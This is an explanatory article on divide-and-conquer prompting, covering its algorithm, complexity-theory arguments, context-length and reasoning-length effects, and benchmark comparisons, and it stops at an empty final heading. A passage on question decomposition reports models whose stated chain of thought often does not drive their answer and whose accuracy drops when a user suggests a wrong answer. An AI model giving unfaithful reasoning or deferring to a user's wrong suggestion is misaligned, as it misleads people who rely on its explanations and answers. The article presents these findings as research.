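# Does splitting a problem into parts and combining the answers make language models more accurate?

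## What is divide-and-conquer prompting?

Divide-and-conquer prompting is a method for getting answers from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A person or program splits a problem into parts, the model answers each part in a separate call (one request and its reply), and a final step, the merge, combines the partial answers into one. The name comes from computer science, where divide-and-conquer algorithms include merge sort, which orders a long list by sorting short parts of it and then joining them.

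*An Examination on the Effectiveness of Divide-and-Conquer Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with a CNN article on the crash of Germanwings Flight 9525 and a three-sentence summary of the article. The first sentence of the summary falsely says that investigators recovered a video of the flight's final moments from the wreckage. In the article, the French prosecutor says that he knows of no such video. The other two sentences concern his appeal for footage and the co-pilot's history of depression. When the researchers put all three sentences into one prompt and asked for contradictions, the model found none and said that the article confirmed the video's existence. When they asked about one sentence at a time, the model flagged only the first.

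The researchers chose this single case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the method helps. They split the summary into sentences but kept the article whole, because it is the evidence for checking each sentence.

### Split, answer, merge

Zhang and colleagues publish the prompts they used for this kind of check. They first tell the model to split the paragraph into sentences, number them as statements and return nothing else. They then give it the role of a "factual contradiction checker" and tell it to answer A if a statement agrees fully with the document or B if it contradicts the document. To merge the answers, they ask whether any of the statements contradicts the document, given the verdicts so far. The answering prompt refers to "a set of statements", so it would also work with several sentences in one call, but their algorithm sends each piece separately.

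The merge step here rejects the whole summary if any sentence is flagged. This helps catch a single false sentence in a long text, but one mistaken flag is enough to reject an accurate summary.

Either the model or a programmer can split the problem. A programmer can cut a text at every full stop or write out the subtasks in advance, and developers seem to prefer to do the splitting themselves. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of prompts found in software code, reports that prompts that spell out the subtasks account for 10.34% of all the prompting techniques counted, while prompts that leave the breakdown to the model account for 0.56%. Those figures cover any instruction to work through parts, so they don't measure how many of the programs give each part its own model call.

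### One level or several

The simplest version of the algorithm has one level:

1. Send the whole input to the model with the split prompt, and receive pieces S₁ to Sₖ.
2. Send each piece to the model in a separate call, with the answering prompt, and add the reply to a list.
3. Send the list to the model with the merge prompt, and return what comes back.

With k pieces, the method takes k + 2 calls, so the Germanwings summary takes five. The answering calls can run at the same time because none of them uses another's reply.

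If the input is very long, some pieces may still be too big after one split. The recursive version therefore adds a measure of size, f, and a threshold, w. After each split, the program runs the whole procedure again on any piece Sᵢ whose size, f(Sᵢ), is larger than w. The model answers the other pieces directly. The program then merges the partial answers level by level until a single answer remains.

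Zhang and colleagues apply the recursive version to multiplication. Take two numbers of 2n digits and cut each in the middle, the first into halves A and B, the second into C and D. Their product is then

A×C×10²ⁿ + A×D×10ⁿ + B×C×10ⁿ + B×D.

To multiply 1,234 by 5,678, the program splits the first number into 12 and 34 and the second into 56 and 78. The four smaller products are 672, 936, 1,904 and 2,652. Shifting them into place gives 6,720,000 + 93,600 + 190,400 + 2,652, which is 7,006,652. The recursion stops at those four products if the threshold is two digits. With a threshold of one digit, each of the four splits into four more, and the program makes sixteen answering calls and five merges. The merge is much harder than in the fact check because the model has to add long numbers, which it can get wrong, and the researchers instruct it in the merge prompt to add "carefully step by step".

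### Tokens, context and answers in one call

Language models read and write text in units called tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. A model's context is all the text available to it when it writes the next token: the instructions, any documents, and what it has already written in the same reply. Claude Platform Docs' *Context windows* gives a limit of a million tokens for most current Anthropic models, but warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows.

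A news article and three sentences are far below that limit, so such a short task doesn't need to be split to make it fit. Splitting it put the false sentence in a prompt with only the article, whereas the single prompt also included two sentences that the model did not object to.

A model can answer a whole problem in one call either directly, without written reasoning, or with a chain of thought, where it writes out intermediate steps first. In an example from *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, Jack has two baskets of three balls each, and the model writes that one basket contains 3 balls, so two contain 2 × 3 = 6. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a question can be enough to make a model do this. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI doesn't show users this text as part of the answer but charges for it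 as output.

A chain of thought often divides a problem too, but all its steps are in one context, where each new step builds on the earlier ones, including any that were wrong. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to choose among methods for breaking up tasks, describes a breakdown within one model call as implicit and a breakdown across several calls as explicit. Divide-and-conquer prompting is explicit by definition.

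### Parallel and sequential pieces

The model can take the sentences in the fact check in any order. Many other problems involve dependence between pieces, where one piece needs information from another. Suppose that Elsa has five apples, Anna has two more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The natural pieces are "How many apples does Anna have?" and "How many do they have together?" A call that received only the second question and the number of apples Elsa has could not answer it, because it would also need to know how many Anna has.

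Least-to-most prompting handles subproblems that depend on each other by solving them in order. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) first have the model list simpler subproblems, then have it solve each one with the earlier answers included in the prompt. One task is to join the last letters of a list of words. The model first solves "think, machine", which gives "ke". The next prompt includes that result, so for "think, machine, learning" the model only has to add a "g". There is no separate merge step because the answer to the last subproblem is the answer to the original problem.

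This worked well on the models of the time. On lists of twelve words, a version of GPT-3 reached 74.0% accuracy with least-to-most prompting and 31.8% with chain-of-thought prompting. Most of the remaining errors occurred in joining the letters, when the model dropped or added one. In a sequential method, such an error carries into every later prompt, and nothing prompts the model to revisit it.

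*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) uses a more flexible arrangement. Given a prompt called the decomposer, the model writes one question at a time and names the handler that should answer it. A handler can be another prompt, a further decomposition, or ordinary software such as a search engine. A controller program adds each answer to the decomposer prompt before the model writes the next question. To join the first letters of "Jack Ryan", the system splits the name into words, asks for the first letter of each word, and merges the letters into "J R".

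The two questions in the middle step there don't depend on each other, so a sequential method can have parallel pieces inside it. Khot and colleagues' recursive method for reversing a list also has parallel pieces. The system halves the list, reverses each half and joins the halves in the opposite order. It keeps halving until each list has at most three items, which a chain of thought can reverse reliably. Liu and colleagues describe the general case as a graph, in which independent subtasks run side by side and the others run after the ones they depend on.

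Zhang and colleagues argue for handling each part in full isolation. They say sequential methods lead the model through a deceptive text in the order its author intended and carry early mistakes forward. That seems right for the Germanwings summary, but isolation has a drawback even there. The second sentence says that the prosecutor asked anyone with "more footage" to hand it over. "More" implies that investigators already have some, which is the false claim in the first sentence. The second sentence looks harmless when read alone, and the model didn't flag it.

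From here on, "divide-and-conquer prompting" means the parallel form, in which the model answers each piece without the answers to the others. We refer to sequential methods by their own names.

### Two origins

Prompting research from 2022 to 2024 developed several ways to split problems into parts. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has models write out their steps, was known to help, but Zhou and colleagues found that it often failed on problems harder than the worked examples in the prompt. Khot and colleagues saw a related weakness, that a few examples of a complex task were not enough to teach a model every step. Both groups responded by giving the steps their own prompts. Zhang and colleagues then studied the simpler practice of cutting the input into similar parts, and asked for which tasks [theory](#) predicts a gain.

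The other line of work is older and began with a question about thinking in general. In a project called *Factored Cognition*, the research organisation Ought explored whether people or machines could solve hard problems through many small contributions from workers who don't know the big picture. Its thought experiment starts with the questions you could answer in fifteen minutes at a computer. You could answer more if you could delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, each with fifteen minutes of its own, who worked so fast that their answers arrived immediately. If every copy also had 100 assistants, there would be 10,000 at the second level, and further levels could be added in the same way. Ought wanted to know which tasks could be done this way and which, if any, never could.

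Ought presented factored cognition in 2018, before prompting was a field of study, partly to produce records of reasoning from which machine-learning systems could learn, as in Paul Christiano's proposal of iterated amplification. By September 2022, Ought had also released a software library for building programs out of many language-model calls, so its work and prompting research largely overlapped. But prompting researchers mostly want a better score on a task that a single call can nearly do, while factored cognition pursues the more ambitious hypothesis that small, mostly independent tasks can add up to sophisticated reasoning.

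Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* that many divide-and-conquer methods predate reasoning models, which can often break up a task and solve the parts on their own. Some newer methods let the model control the splitting. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, the model writes code that cuts up a long prompt and calls a model on the slices. In *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (2026), researchers train a model to list more than three subproblems without solving them, then put the whole list into a second prompt, so the subproblems are written out but kept together.

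### More accurate than what?

Direct answers are the easiest baseline to beat, so comparing against them can make almost any method look good. Liu, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Direct answers scored 32.78%. A sequential method that first lists the subtasks and then works through them in further calls scored 92.47%. Chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning in a single call, scored 93.45%, so a gain this large did not require splitting the problem across calls.

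A chain of thought is therefore the more informative comparison, and splitting can beat it. On a task that asks for a story containing the answers to five trivia questions, the same researchers' graph-based method scored 64.34%, against 49.58% for a chain of thought and 46.50% for a direct answer. But across their tests that method used about four times as many tokens as the single-call methods, which raises the question of how much other methods could improve with the same number of tokens.

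The obvious alternative to splitting a problem is to sample several answers to the whole problem and keep the most common one. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation of seven strategies, including least-to-most prompting, under a shared cap of 20 queries or 10,000 tokens. Voting over repeated chains of thought beat the others and used less of the budget. The evaluation did not include parallel splitting, so it doesn't show whether that method improves accuracy, but a splitting method should do at least as well as voting under the same cap.

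Comparisons at equal token budgets need to state the budget, because the result can change with its size. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares a single model with a sequence of model calls on questions that require several facts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 100 reasoning tokens, the sequence led by 46.2% to 33.3%. At 1,000 tokens, the single model led by 55.1% to 50.7%. The researchers found the provider's token counts too unreliable to compare, so they matched the requested budgets instead, and each system's actual token use is uncertain.

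## Why might a model answer the parts better than the whole?

A single call with the whole problem in its context has all the information that the separate calls have, so an ideal model would do at least as well without the split, as *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* argues. Any gain from splitting must therefore come from the limits of real models. A model can do only so much computation before it answers, it tends to make more mistakes when its context is long, and it reasons less about each question when the prompt contains several. For current models, the evidence is strongest for the last of these limits.

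### Limited computation per answer

Most of today's language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. To produce a token, a transformer passes the context through each layer once. A longer input adds parallel computation but no sequential steps, so a model that answers directly takes the same number of sequential steps on a hard question as on an easy one.

Computer scientists study such limits with circuits made of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest run of gates from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input grows and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. These circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*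 (2025), TC⁰ covers sorting and the multiplication and division of whole numbers. In the class NC¹, the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the input length adds a constant amount to the depth. NC¹ contains all of TC⁰, and most researchers believe it contains more.

Zhang and colleagues prove that direct answers stay within TC⁰, while recursive splitting can solve everything in NC¹. Writing S for the set of problems that each method can solve, their theorem is

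S(direct) ⊂ TC⁰ ⊆ NC¹ ⊆ S(split).

The proof uses the problem of deciding whether one tree, the pattern, matches some part of a second tree, where every node in both trees has one of two colours and at most two children. This problem is as hard as any in NC¹. The program splits the pattern at its root into a left and a right branch, then splits each branch in the same way until only single nodes remain. For each single node, the model lists the nodes in the second tree that have the same colour. To merge the answers for two branches, the model marks a node of the second tree if it has the colour of the pattern's root and its two children match the two branches, in either order. The researchers construct one transformer of fixed size that can split, answer or merge, depending on the prompt.

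The extra power comes from the recursion. Each level of merging adds another round of computation, and deeper patterns need more levels. The one-level version has only three rounds, however many pieces there are, and three fixed-depth circuits in a row are still a fixed-depth circuit. The theorem therefore can't explain why a model would check a three-sentence summary better one sentence at a time. Zhang and colleagues apply it to fact-checking because one could describe two trees in words and ask whether the descriptions agree. But that shows only that some fact-checking problems are hard in this sense, and ordinary ones may not be.

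The two halves of the theorem also apply to slightly different transformers. The limit on direct answers is for transformers that store numbers with a fixed number of digits, while the tree-matching transformer needs more digits as the input grows. If both may use more digits, a transformer that answers directly can still solve only problems in TC⁰, but splitting is certain to solve more problems only if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

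### What a chain of thought can do

A chain of thought avoids the same limit, because every token the model writes becomes input for another pass through the layers. Zhang and colleagues' other main result is that a chain of thought can solve any problem that splitting can. In their two-sentence proof, they prompt the model to generate, in a single call, everything that the separate calls would produce, one output after another.

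According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer remains within TC⁰ if the number of steps in its chain of thought grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in a time that also grows as a fixed power. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits this result to Merrill and Sabharwal. P includes all of NC¹, and therefore the tree-matching problem. These results describe what an idealised transformer could do with the right weights, and a trained model may fall well short.

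Some problems also suit a chain of thought better than splitting. *Let Me Think!* (2025) considers whether two points in a network are connected. A transformer probably can't determine this in general without a chain of thought, but with one it can follow the links from point to point. Cutting the list of links into pieces would not help much, because the path may run through several pieces.

Splitting doesn't reduce the total amount of computation either. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single model can imitate any group of cooperating models by playing each in turn, with the same total work up to a constant factor. But a group can save time. To find out whether a string of N bits contains an odd number of ones, a single model needs a reasoning chain whose length grows in proportion to N.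 With w models, each can handle N/w bits, and combining their results takes about log w further rounds.

The computation argument is therefore weak for models that reason before they answer, but it still matters for problems whose reasoning would not fit into one context. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies a model that can call itself on a subproblem and get back only the answer. If each context can hold S tokens, including the input, such a model can solve problems that take time exponential in S. A single chain of thought would need an exponentially longer context. The calls run one after another and can use earlier answers, so the setting is broader than divide-and-conquer prompting. The advantage also requires deep recursion. With one level of calls, the model can do no more than a single chain that regularly summarises its work and deletes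 the rest.

### Shorter contexts

Zhang and colleagues accept that a chain of thought is the more powerful method in principle. They argue that splitting can still give better answers because the model writes each token with less context. If a prompt has C tokens, the model writes its first token with C tokens of context, its second with C + 1, and so on. Over a reply of R tokens, the average context is C + (R − 1)/2 tokens.

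Now suppose that a task has k independent pieces, and that the replies to them are r₁, r₂, … rₖ tokens long. If the model answers them all in one chain, the average context is

C + (r₁ + … + rₖ − 1) / 2.

If it answers them in separate calls, each reply starts again from C, and the average is

C + [(r₁ − 1)² + … + (rₖ − 1)²] / [2 × (r₁ + … + rₖ)].

The derivation in their appendix has rᵢ(rᵢ − 1) where this formula has (rᵢ − 1)², but the results differ by less than half a token.

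With ten pieces, replies of 100 tokens and a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the average context is about 2,500 tokens in one chain and 2,049 in separate calls. The reduction is only 18% because every call still includes the full prompt. If the program could also divide the input, so that each call included only 200 tokens of it, the average would fall to about 250. So when replies are short, most of the possible reduction comes from splitting the input, which can't be done when every piece needs the same article as evidence.

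Long reasoning changes this. If each reply ran to 10,000 tokens, the average would be about 52,000 tokens in one chain and 7,000 in separate calls, even if each call included the full prompt. This assumes that a model would write as much about each piece in either case, but the experiments below show that it often doesn't.

A shorter context only helps if length itself causes mistakes. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by inserting irrelevant text between the information and the question in short problems. They separately asked the models to recite the information word for word, to check that they could still find it. With about 30,000 tokens of padding, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, could do so for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%.

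The padding might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced it with spaces, and then blocked the model from attending to it. The model could then use only the information and the question, as in the short prompt, but the two were farther apart. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list of 50 still fell from 97% to 47% with 30,000 blocked tokens. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, it fell from 86.1% to 66.5%.

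The padding hurt larger models less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every addition problem right with 30,000 spaces in the prompt. On GSM8K, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points and Gemini gained 6.2. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the main tests used at least several thousand tokens of padding, so the results give little reason to expect that cutting a context from 2,500 tokens to 2,049 would help.

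Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model recites the relevant information, then solves the problem in a new, short prompt containing only the recited text. With 26,250 tokens of padding, this raised the GSM8K accuracy of Mistral 7B, another small model, from 35.5% to 66.7%. Reciting alone accounts for some of that gain, since accuracy also rose from 70.6% to 76.2% with no padding. But the gain was much larger on the long prompts, which suggests that most of the benefit came from removing the padding.

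### Many tokens or many questions?

A longer prompt often gives a model more work as well as more text. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, tried to separate the effects of the two. They gave 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, simple tasks such as counting the positive reviews in a list, and used only items that every model had classified correctly when given one at a time. Success rates fell slowly at first, dropped noticeably above 200 items, and were below 20% for every model at 2,000.

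The number of items seemed to matter more than the length of the text. Adding filler to each item, which raised the average length from 136 to 326 tokens, hardly changed success rates. Across all the tests, success correlated more strongly with the number of items (−0.61) than with prompt length (−0.37). Among prompts with the same number of items, length made no clear difference.

This is weaker evidence for splitting than it looks, because the model had to get the total exactly right. Suppose a model classifies each item correctly 99.9% of the time, whether alone or in a list, and any error makes the total wrong. It would get the total right for 82% of lists of 200 items but only 14% of lists of 2,000. Classifying each item in its own call would not improve those figures. To tell whether splitting helps, we need to know whether a model answers each question less accurately when the prompt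 contains others.

### More reasoning for each piece

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, reversed divide-and-conquer prompting by joining separate questions into one prompt. They tested seven open models and Claude Opus 5 on eight sets of questions, including mathematics, science and general knowledge. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in all three attempts when each was asked alone. They then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these questions into a prompt, without changing their wording, and graded each answer separately. Because a model could have passed the initial selection by luck on some questions, they compared the results with fresh runs of each question alone.

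Grouping questions in one prompt lowered accuracy on six of the eight sets. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points when ten questions shared a prompt, and several smaller models lost much more. Most responses used less than a quarter of the available context, so the models weren't running out of room. On the other two sets, one of one-word factual questions and one of yes-or-no questions that need a little common sense, grouping generally did no harm and often helped. The main exception was one small model that stopped following the answer format.

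The researchers then counted how many thinking tokens the open models used per question. With k questions in the prompt, thinking per question fell to roughly k^−0.54 of its length when alone (the median over models and question sets). That is about 29% with ten questions and 20% with twenty. The drop was much smaller for Qwen3.8 27B, the newest open model in the study. Its median exponent was −0.15, which leaves 71% at ten questions. The researchers did not measure thinking per question for Claude Opus 5.

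Grouping questions cut the model's thinking by about the same percentage on questions that took a lot of thinking alone as on those that took little. A model that spends a long time on an easy question mostly repeats or rechecks work, so it can think less and still be right. On a question that needs a long solution, the same percentage cut can remove a necessary step. Li and colleagues call questions that fail in this way fragile. For a given model, much the same questions were fragile at different group sizes (correlation 0.81). Between different models the correlation was only 0.24, so a question that one model needs to answer alone may be safe to group for another.

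Other features of a shared prompt could also cause mistakes, so the researchers gave the models one question at a time and stopped their thinking at the length it had reached when the questions were grouped. Accuracy fell in the same pattern, with the largest losses on questions that needed long reasoning. So less thinking is enough to cause this kind of failure. It is harder to tell how much of the original drop it explains, because cutting a model off mid-thought lowered accuracy more than letting it plan a shorter answer.

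Irrelevant text can have a similar effect. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems in several settings. In one, the prompt also contained a second problem, and in another, a long passage of Shakespeare came before the problem. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the reduction in reasoning tokens per problem compared with when the model had the problem alone.

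| Model | Problem alone | With a second problem | After Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 67.0% (41% less) | 80.3% (14% less) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 65.0% (34% less) | 70.8% (21% less) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 62.4% (30% less) | 67.8% (43% less) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% (28% less) | 64.0% (51% less) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 52.8% (39% less) | 67.0% (32% less) |

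All five models reasoned less in both settings, and all were less accurate. Some of the harm from long contexts may therefore come from shorter reasoning. But reasoning length can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-27B reasoned for longer with a second problem than after text from Shakespeare, and still got fewer problems right.

Most of the missing reasoning was checking. In tests on easier mathematics problems, another model, Qwen3-32B, wrote 12.4% less up to its first candidate answer and 36.1% less after that answer when the prompt included the irrelevant passage. Rodionov and colleagues also took nearly finished reasoning, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text in the prompt, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. It also wrote words such as "wait" and "but"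 less often when the irrelevant text was there.

Less checking doesn't always lower accuracy much. The largest cut in the main tests was 74%, when Gemini 3 Flash Preview answered GPQA-Diamond questions, each after an unrelated one in the same conversation. Its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%.

Nobody told the models in these experiments to save tokens, but when a prompt does set one token limit for several questions, models divide it badly. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with points for each question and a token limit for the whole exam. The models mostly worked through the questions in order and used fewer tokens on the later ones, and the points made little difference. On exams of 20 questions, DeepSeek-V4 Flash did substantial work on only 23% of the questions. When told to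 plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but still didn't favour the questions worth more points. Asking each question in a separate call with its own limit would at least give every question some tokens.

### Which pieces need their own call?

If grouping lowers accuracy only on fragile questions, the others can share a prompt. Li and colleagues tested this by choosing a group size for each question, from 1 to 20, based on how much accuracy it had lost in earlier runs. Excluding a set of competition problems so fragile that nearly all had to be answered alone, this method used 43% fewer tokens than answering every question separately, and accuracy was 0.6 points higher. Random groups of six saved more tokens on GPQA-Diamond but lowered accuracy by 10.5 points on average.

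Claude Opus 5 lost less accuracy. On all of GPQA-Diamond, including questions it sometimes got wrong alone, random groups of six lowered its accuracy by 0.9 points and saved 18% of its tokens. Groups chosen by fragility lowered accuracy by 0.4 points and saved 24%. Training may reduce the problem further. Across three training stages of another model, OLMo 3 7B, grouping shortened its thinking per question by similar amounts, but the final stage of reinforcement learning left the model better able to answer correctly with less thinking.

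Fragile questions are hard to identify in advance. For the open models, the researchers identified them by running each question ten times alone and ten times at each group size, which makes sense only for questions that come up repeatedly. They also trained a simple predictor to estimate fragility from a question's wording. Using it saved 31% of tokens across the open models and question sets with little loss of accuracy, but for Claude Opus 5 it saved almost nothing and lowered accuracy by 2.0 points.

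## Does it beat a single prompt on checking, arithmetic and question answering?

Splitting problems made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 better at finding false statements in short texts and at long multiplication. It helped less with question answering. A 2023 model was less accurate when it answered sub-questions in isolation than when it wrote a chain of thought. Those models are several generations old. Most later comparisons are about fact-checking, and their results are mixed.

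### Checking summaries sentence by sentence

Zhang and colleagues tested the sentence-by-sentence check from the Germanwings example on HaluEval, a benchmark in which some summaries contain falsehoods ChatGPT made up. They compared it with five other methods, including tree of thoughts, in which the model proposes several lines of reasoning and searches among them. In the table, precision is the share of flagged summaries that were false, and recall is the share of false summaries the model flagged.

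| Method | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 precision | GPT-4 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 61.3% | 72.7% | 93.4% | 48.8% |
| Chain of thought | 64.3% | 76.1% | 90.1% | 58.7% |
| Voting over chains of thought | 64.3% | 76.4% | 90.4% | 59.0% |
| Tree of thoughts | 59.9% | 71.7% | 75.5% | 64.3% |
| Least-to-most | 64.9% | 77.1% | 90.7% | 60.4% |
| Divide-and-conquer | 75.6% | 79.0% | 85.4% | 70.0% |

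Splitting scored highest with both models, but its lead over the best alternative shrank from 10.6 points with GPT-3.5 to 1.9 with GPT-4. When GPT-4 answered directly, it flagged fewer than half of the false summaries, but nearly all of the summaries it flagged were false. Checking each sentence separately caught many more false summaries but also raised more false alarms.

Both changes make sense under a merge rule that rejects a summary on a single flag. The model is less likely to pass over a false sentence when it has to give a verdict on each one, but false alarms add up. Suppose the model wrongly flags a share p of accurate sentences, and its mistakes are independent. It will then reject an accurate text of n sentences with probability

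1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 3%, that comes to about 22% for eight sentences and 46% for twenty.

The GPT-4 figures for HaluEval are consistent with a test set split equally between accurate and false summaries. If so, GPT-4 wrongly rejected about 3% of the accurate summaries when it answered directly and 12% when it checked each sentence. But it also caught 21 more of every 100 false summaries when it checked each sentence, so its overall accuracy rose.

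This tradeoff looks worse when false summaries are rare. If 5% of summaries were false and the error rates stayed the same, direct answers would be right 94% of the time and splitting 87%. The two methods would be equally accurate if about 29% of summaries were false. An editor who uses the model to decide which texts to read closely might still prefer splitting, because missing a false summary can do more harm than rechecking an accurate one.

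There was no such trade-off with GPT-3.5. Its direct answers already included many false alarms, and splitting raised precision from 62.1% to 77.4% and recall from 61.3% to 72.0%.

The second test used SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with abstracts of research papers. The researchers had GPT-4 expand each claim into an article, and the models then checked the article against the abstract. The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. With GPT-4, splitting scored 81.1, against 77.3 for tree of thoughts, the next best method, and 69.2 for a direct answer. Splitting raised recall from the direct answer's 55% to 86% but lowered precision from 94% to 77%, so nearly a quarter of the articles it flagged were accurate. With GPT-3.5, splitting scored 76.9 and a direct answer 72.1, and the other four methods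 all scored lower than the direct answer.

### Multiplication and addition

For arithmetic, Zhang and colleagues used the recursive version of the method and measured edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. On long multiplication, splitting gave smaller edit distances than every other method they tried, with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On addition, neither splitting nor the chain-of-thought methods did significantly better than asking for the answer directly.

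The researchers had predicted this pattern. In theory, a transformer can add two numbers directly, whereas multiplication is among the hardest problems in TC⁰ and can also be split into independent smaller products. The results fit that explanation but only weakly support it, because long multiplication also has many more steps where a model can make a mistake.

A smaller edit distance also doesn't mean that more answers were right. If a model gives 7,006,752 as the product of 1,234 and 5,678, the edit distance is only 1, but the answer is wrong.

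### Sub-questions in isolation

When the problem is a question, the model usually has to write the parts itself. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works with an Anthropic model built on the same base model as Claude 1.3. The test used 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets: two that often require several facts or steps, one on elementary science, and one on common misconceptions.

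In their isolated method, factored decomposition, the model lists sub-questions and answers each in a separate call that doesn't include the original question. To find out whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, it asks when each band formed and gets 1996 and 2004. A final call answers the original question from the list of results. If a sub-question depends on an earlier answer, the model first inserts that answer into the sub-question, so the method is only partly parallel. For comparison, the researchers had the model write sub-questions and answers in a similar format within one context.

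| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | Final answers changed by a planted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, with worked examples | 79.7% | 16.6 points | – |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 21.3 points | 9.6% |
| Sub-questions in one context | 85.6% | 29.1 points | 28.7% |
| Sub-questions in isolation | 81.8% | 9.2 points | 33.6% |

Direct answers without worked examples scored 72.8%, so answering sub-questions in isolation beat both kinds of direct answer on average. But it scored 3.8 points lower than answering sub-questions in one context and 4.2 points lower than an ordinary chain of thought, and it lost to both on all four question sets. On elementary science, it scored 85.7%, below even the 88.0% for direct answers with worked examples.

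One likely cause is that the model worded some sub-questions poorly. It sometimes wrote one that nobody could answer without the original question, then repeated it instead of fixing it.

In return, the model's stated reasoning became more faithful, meaning that it had more influence on the answer. To test this, the researchers planted a mistake in the reasoning, let the model continue from there, and checked whether its final answer changed. With a chain of thought it usually didn't, which suggests that the model would often have given the same answer whatever reasoning it wrote. They also cut the reasoning short at different points and found that, with isolated sub-questions, the model needed more of its reasoning to reach the same final answer.

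This kind of faithfulness has a drawback, because if the final answer depends on the sub-answers, a genuine mistake in one of them is more likely to make the final answer wrong.

Isolating sub-questions can also protect accuracy when a prompt is misleading. In another test, the user's message said that a wrong answer was probably correct. The isolated sub-questions left out that remark, and the method lost much less accuracy than the others. Subtracting the losses in the table from the original scores gives about 73% for isolated sub-questions and 65% for chain of thought, which had scored higher without the remark. This fits Zhang and colleagues' argument that separate calls help with deceptive texts, although here the misleading text was the user's remark, not the material to check.

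### Harder versions of simple tasks

Least-to-most and decomposed prompting produced some of the largest gains, on tasks that split in an obvious way into simple steps. In SCAN, for example, a model translates commands into actions, so that "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. On a version that tests long commands, Zhou and colleagues raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy from 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting to 99.7% with least-to-most prompting. Their method also used a separate prompt with eight examples of how to break up a command. The chain-of-thought prompt had nothing equivalent, so those examples may account for part of the gain.

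On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, accuracy rose only from 60.9% to 62.4%. It rose from 39.1% to 45.2% on problems that take at least five steps, but fell from 76.7% to 74.5% on two-step problems. The model wrote the breakdown and the solution in a single call, so this test doesn't measure what separate calls add.

The model could also solve almost all of the problems it had failed if a person wrote the breakdown, so the hard part was finding the right split. On numerical questions about passages of text, most of which are easy to split, least-to-most prompting scored 82.5% against 74.8% for a chain of thought on general passages, and 73.4% against 59.6% on passages about football.

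Khot and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of separate prompts. They extended the "Jack Ryan" task to letters at other positions, and compared decomposed prompting with a chain of thought that spelled out the same steps. Decomposed prompting stayed close to 100% accuracy as the names grew longer, while the accuracy of the chain-of-thought methods fell noticeably. Since the procedure was the same, the advantage must have come from giving each step its own prompt and examples.

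The paper's other results are harder to interpret. On questions that require several facts from Wikipedia, decomposed prompting beat a single search followed by an answer in all but one of the main comparisons. But it ran a new search for each sub-question, so it may have done better because it found better documents. Accuracy also rose from 36% to 50.6% on GSM8K and from 78% to 95% on another set of arithmetic problems. Those gains came from a second call that read the final answer out of a finished chain of thought, so they don't show that splitting the problem itself helps.

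All of these experiments used models from 2022 or earlier. With the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, a sequence of calls did best only when the reasoning budget was very small.

### Splitting claims in fact-checking

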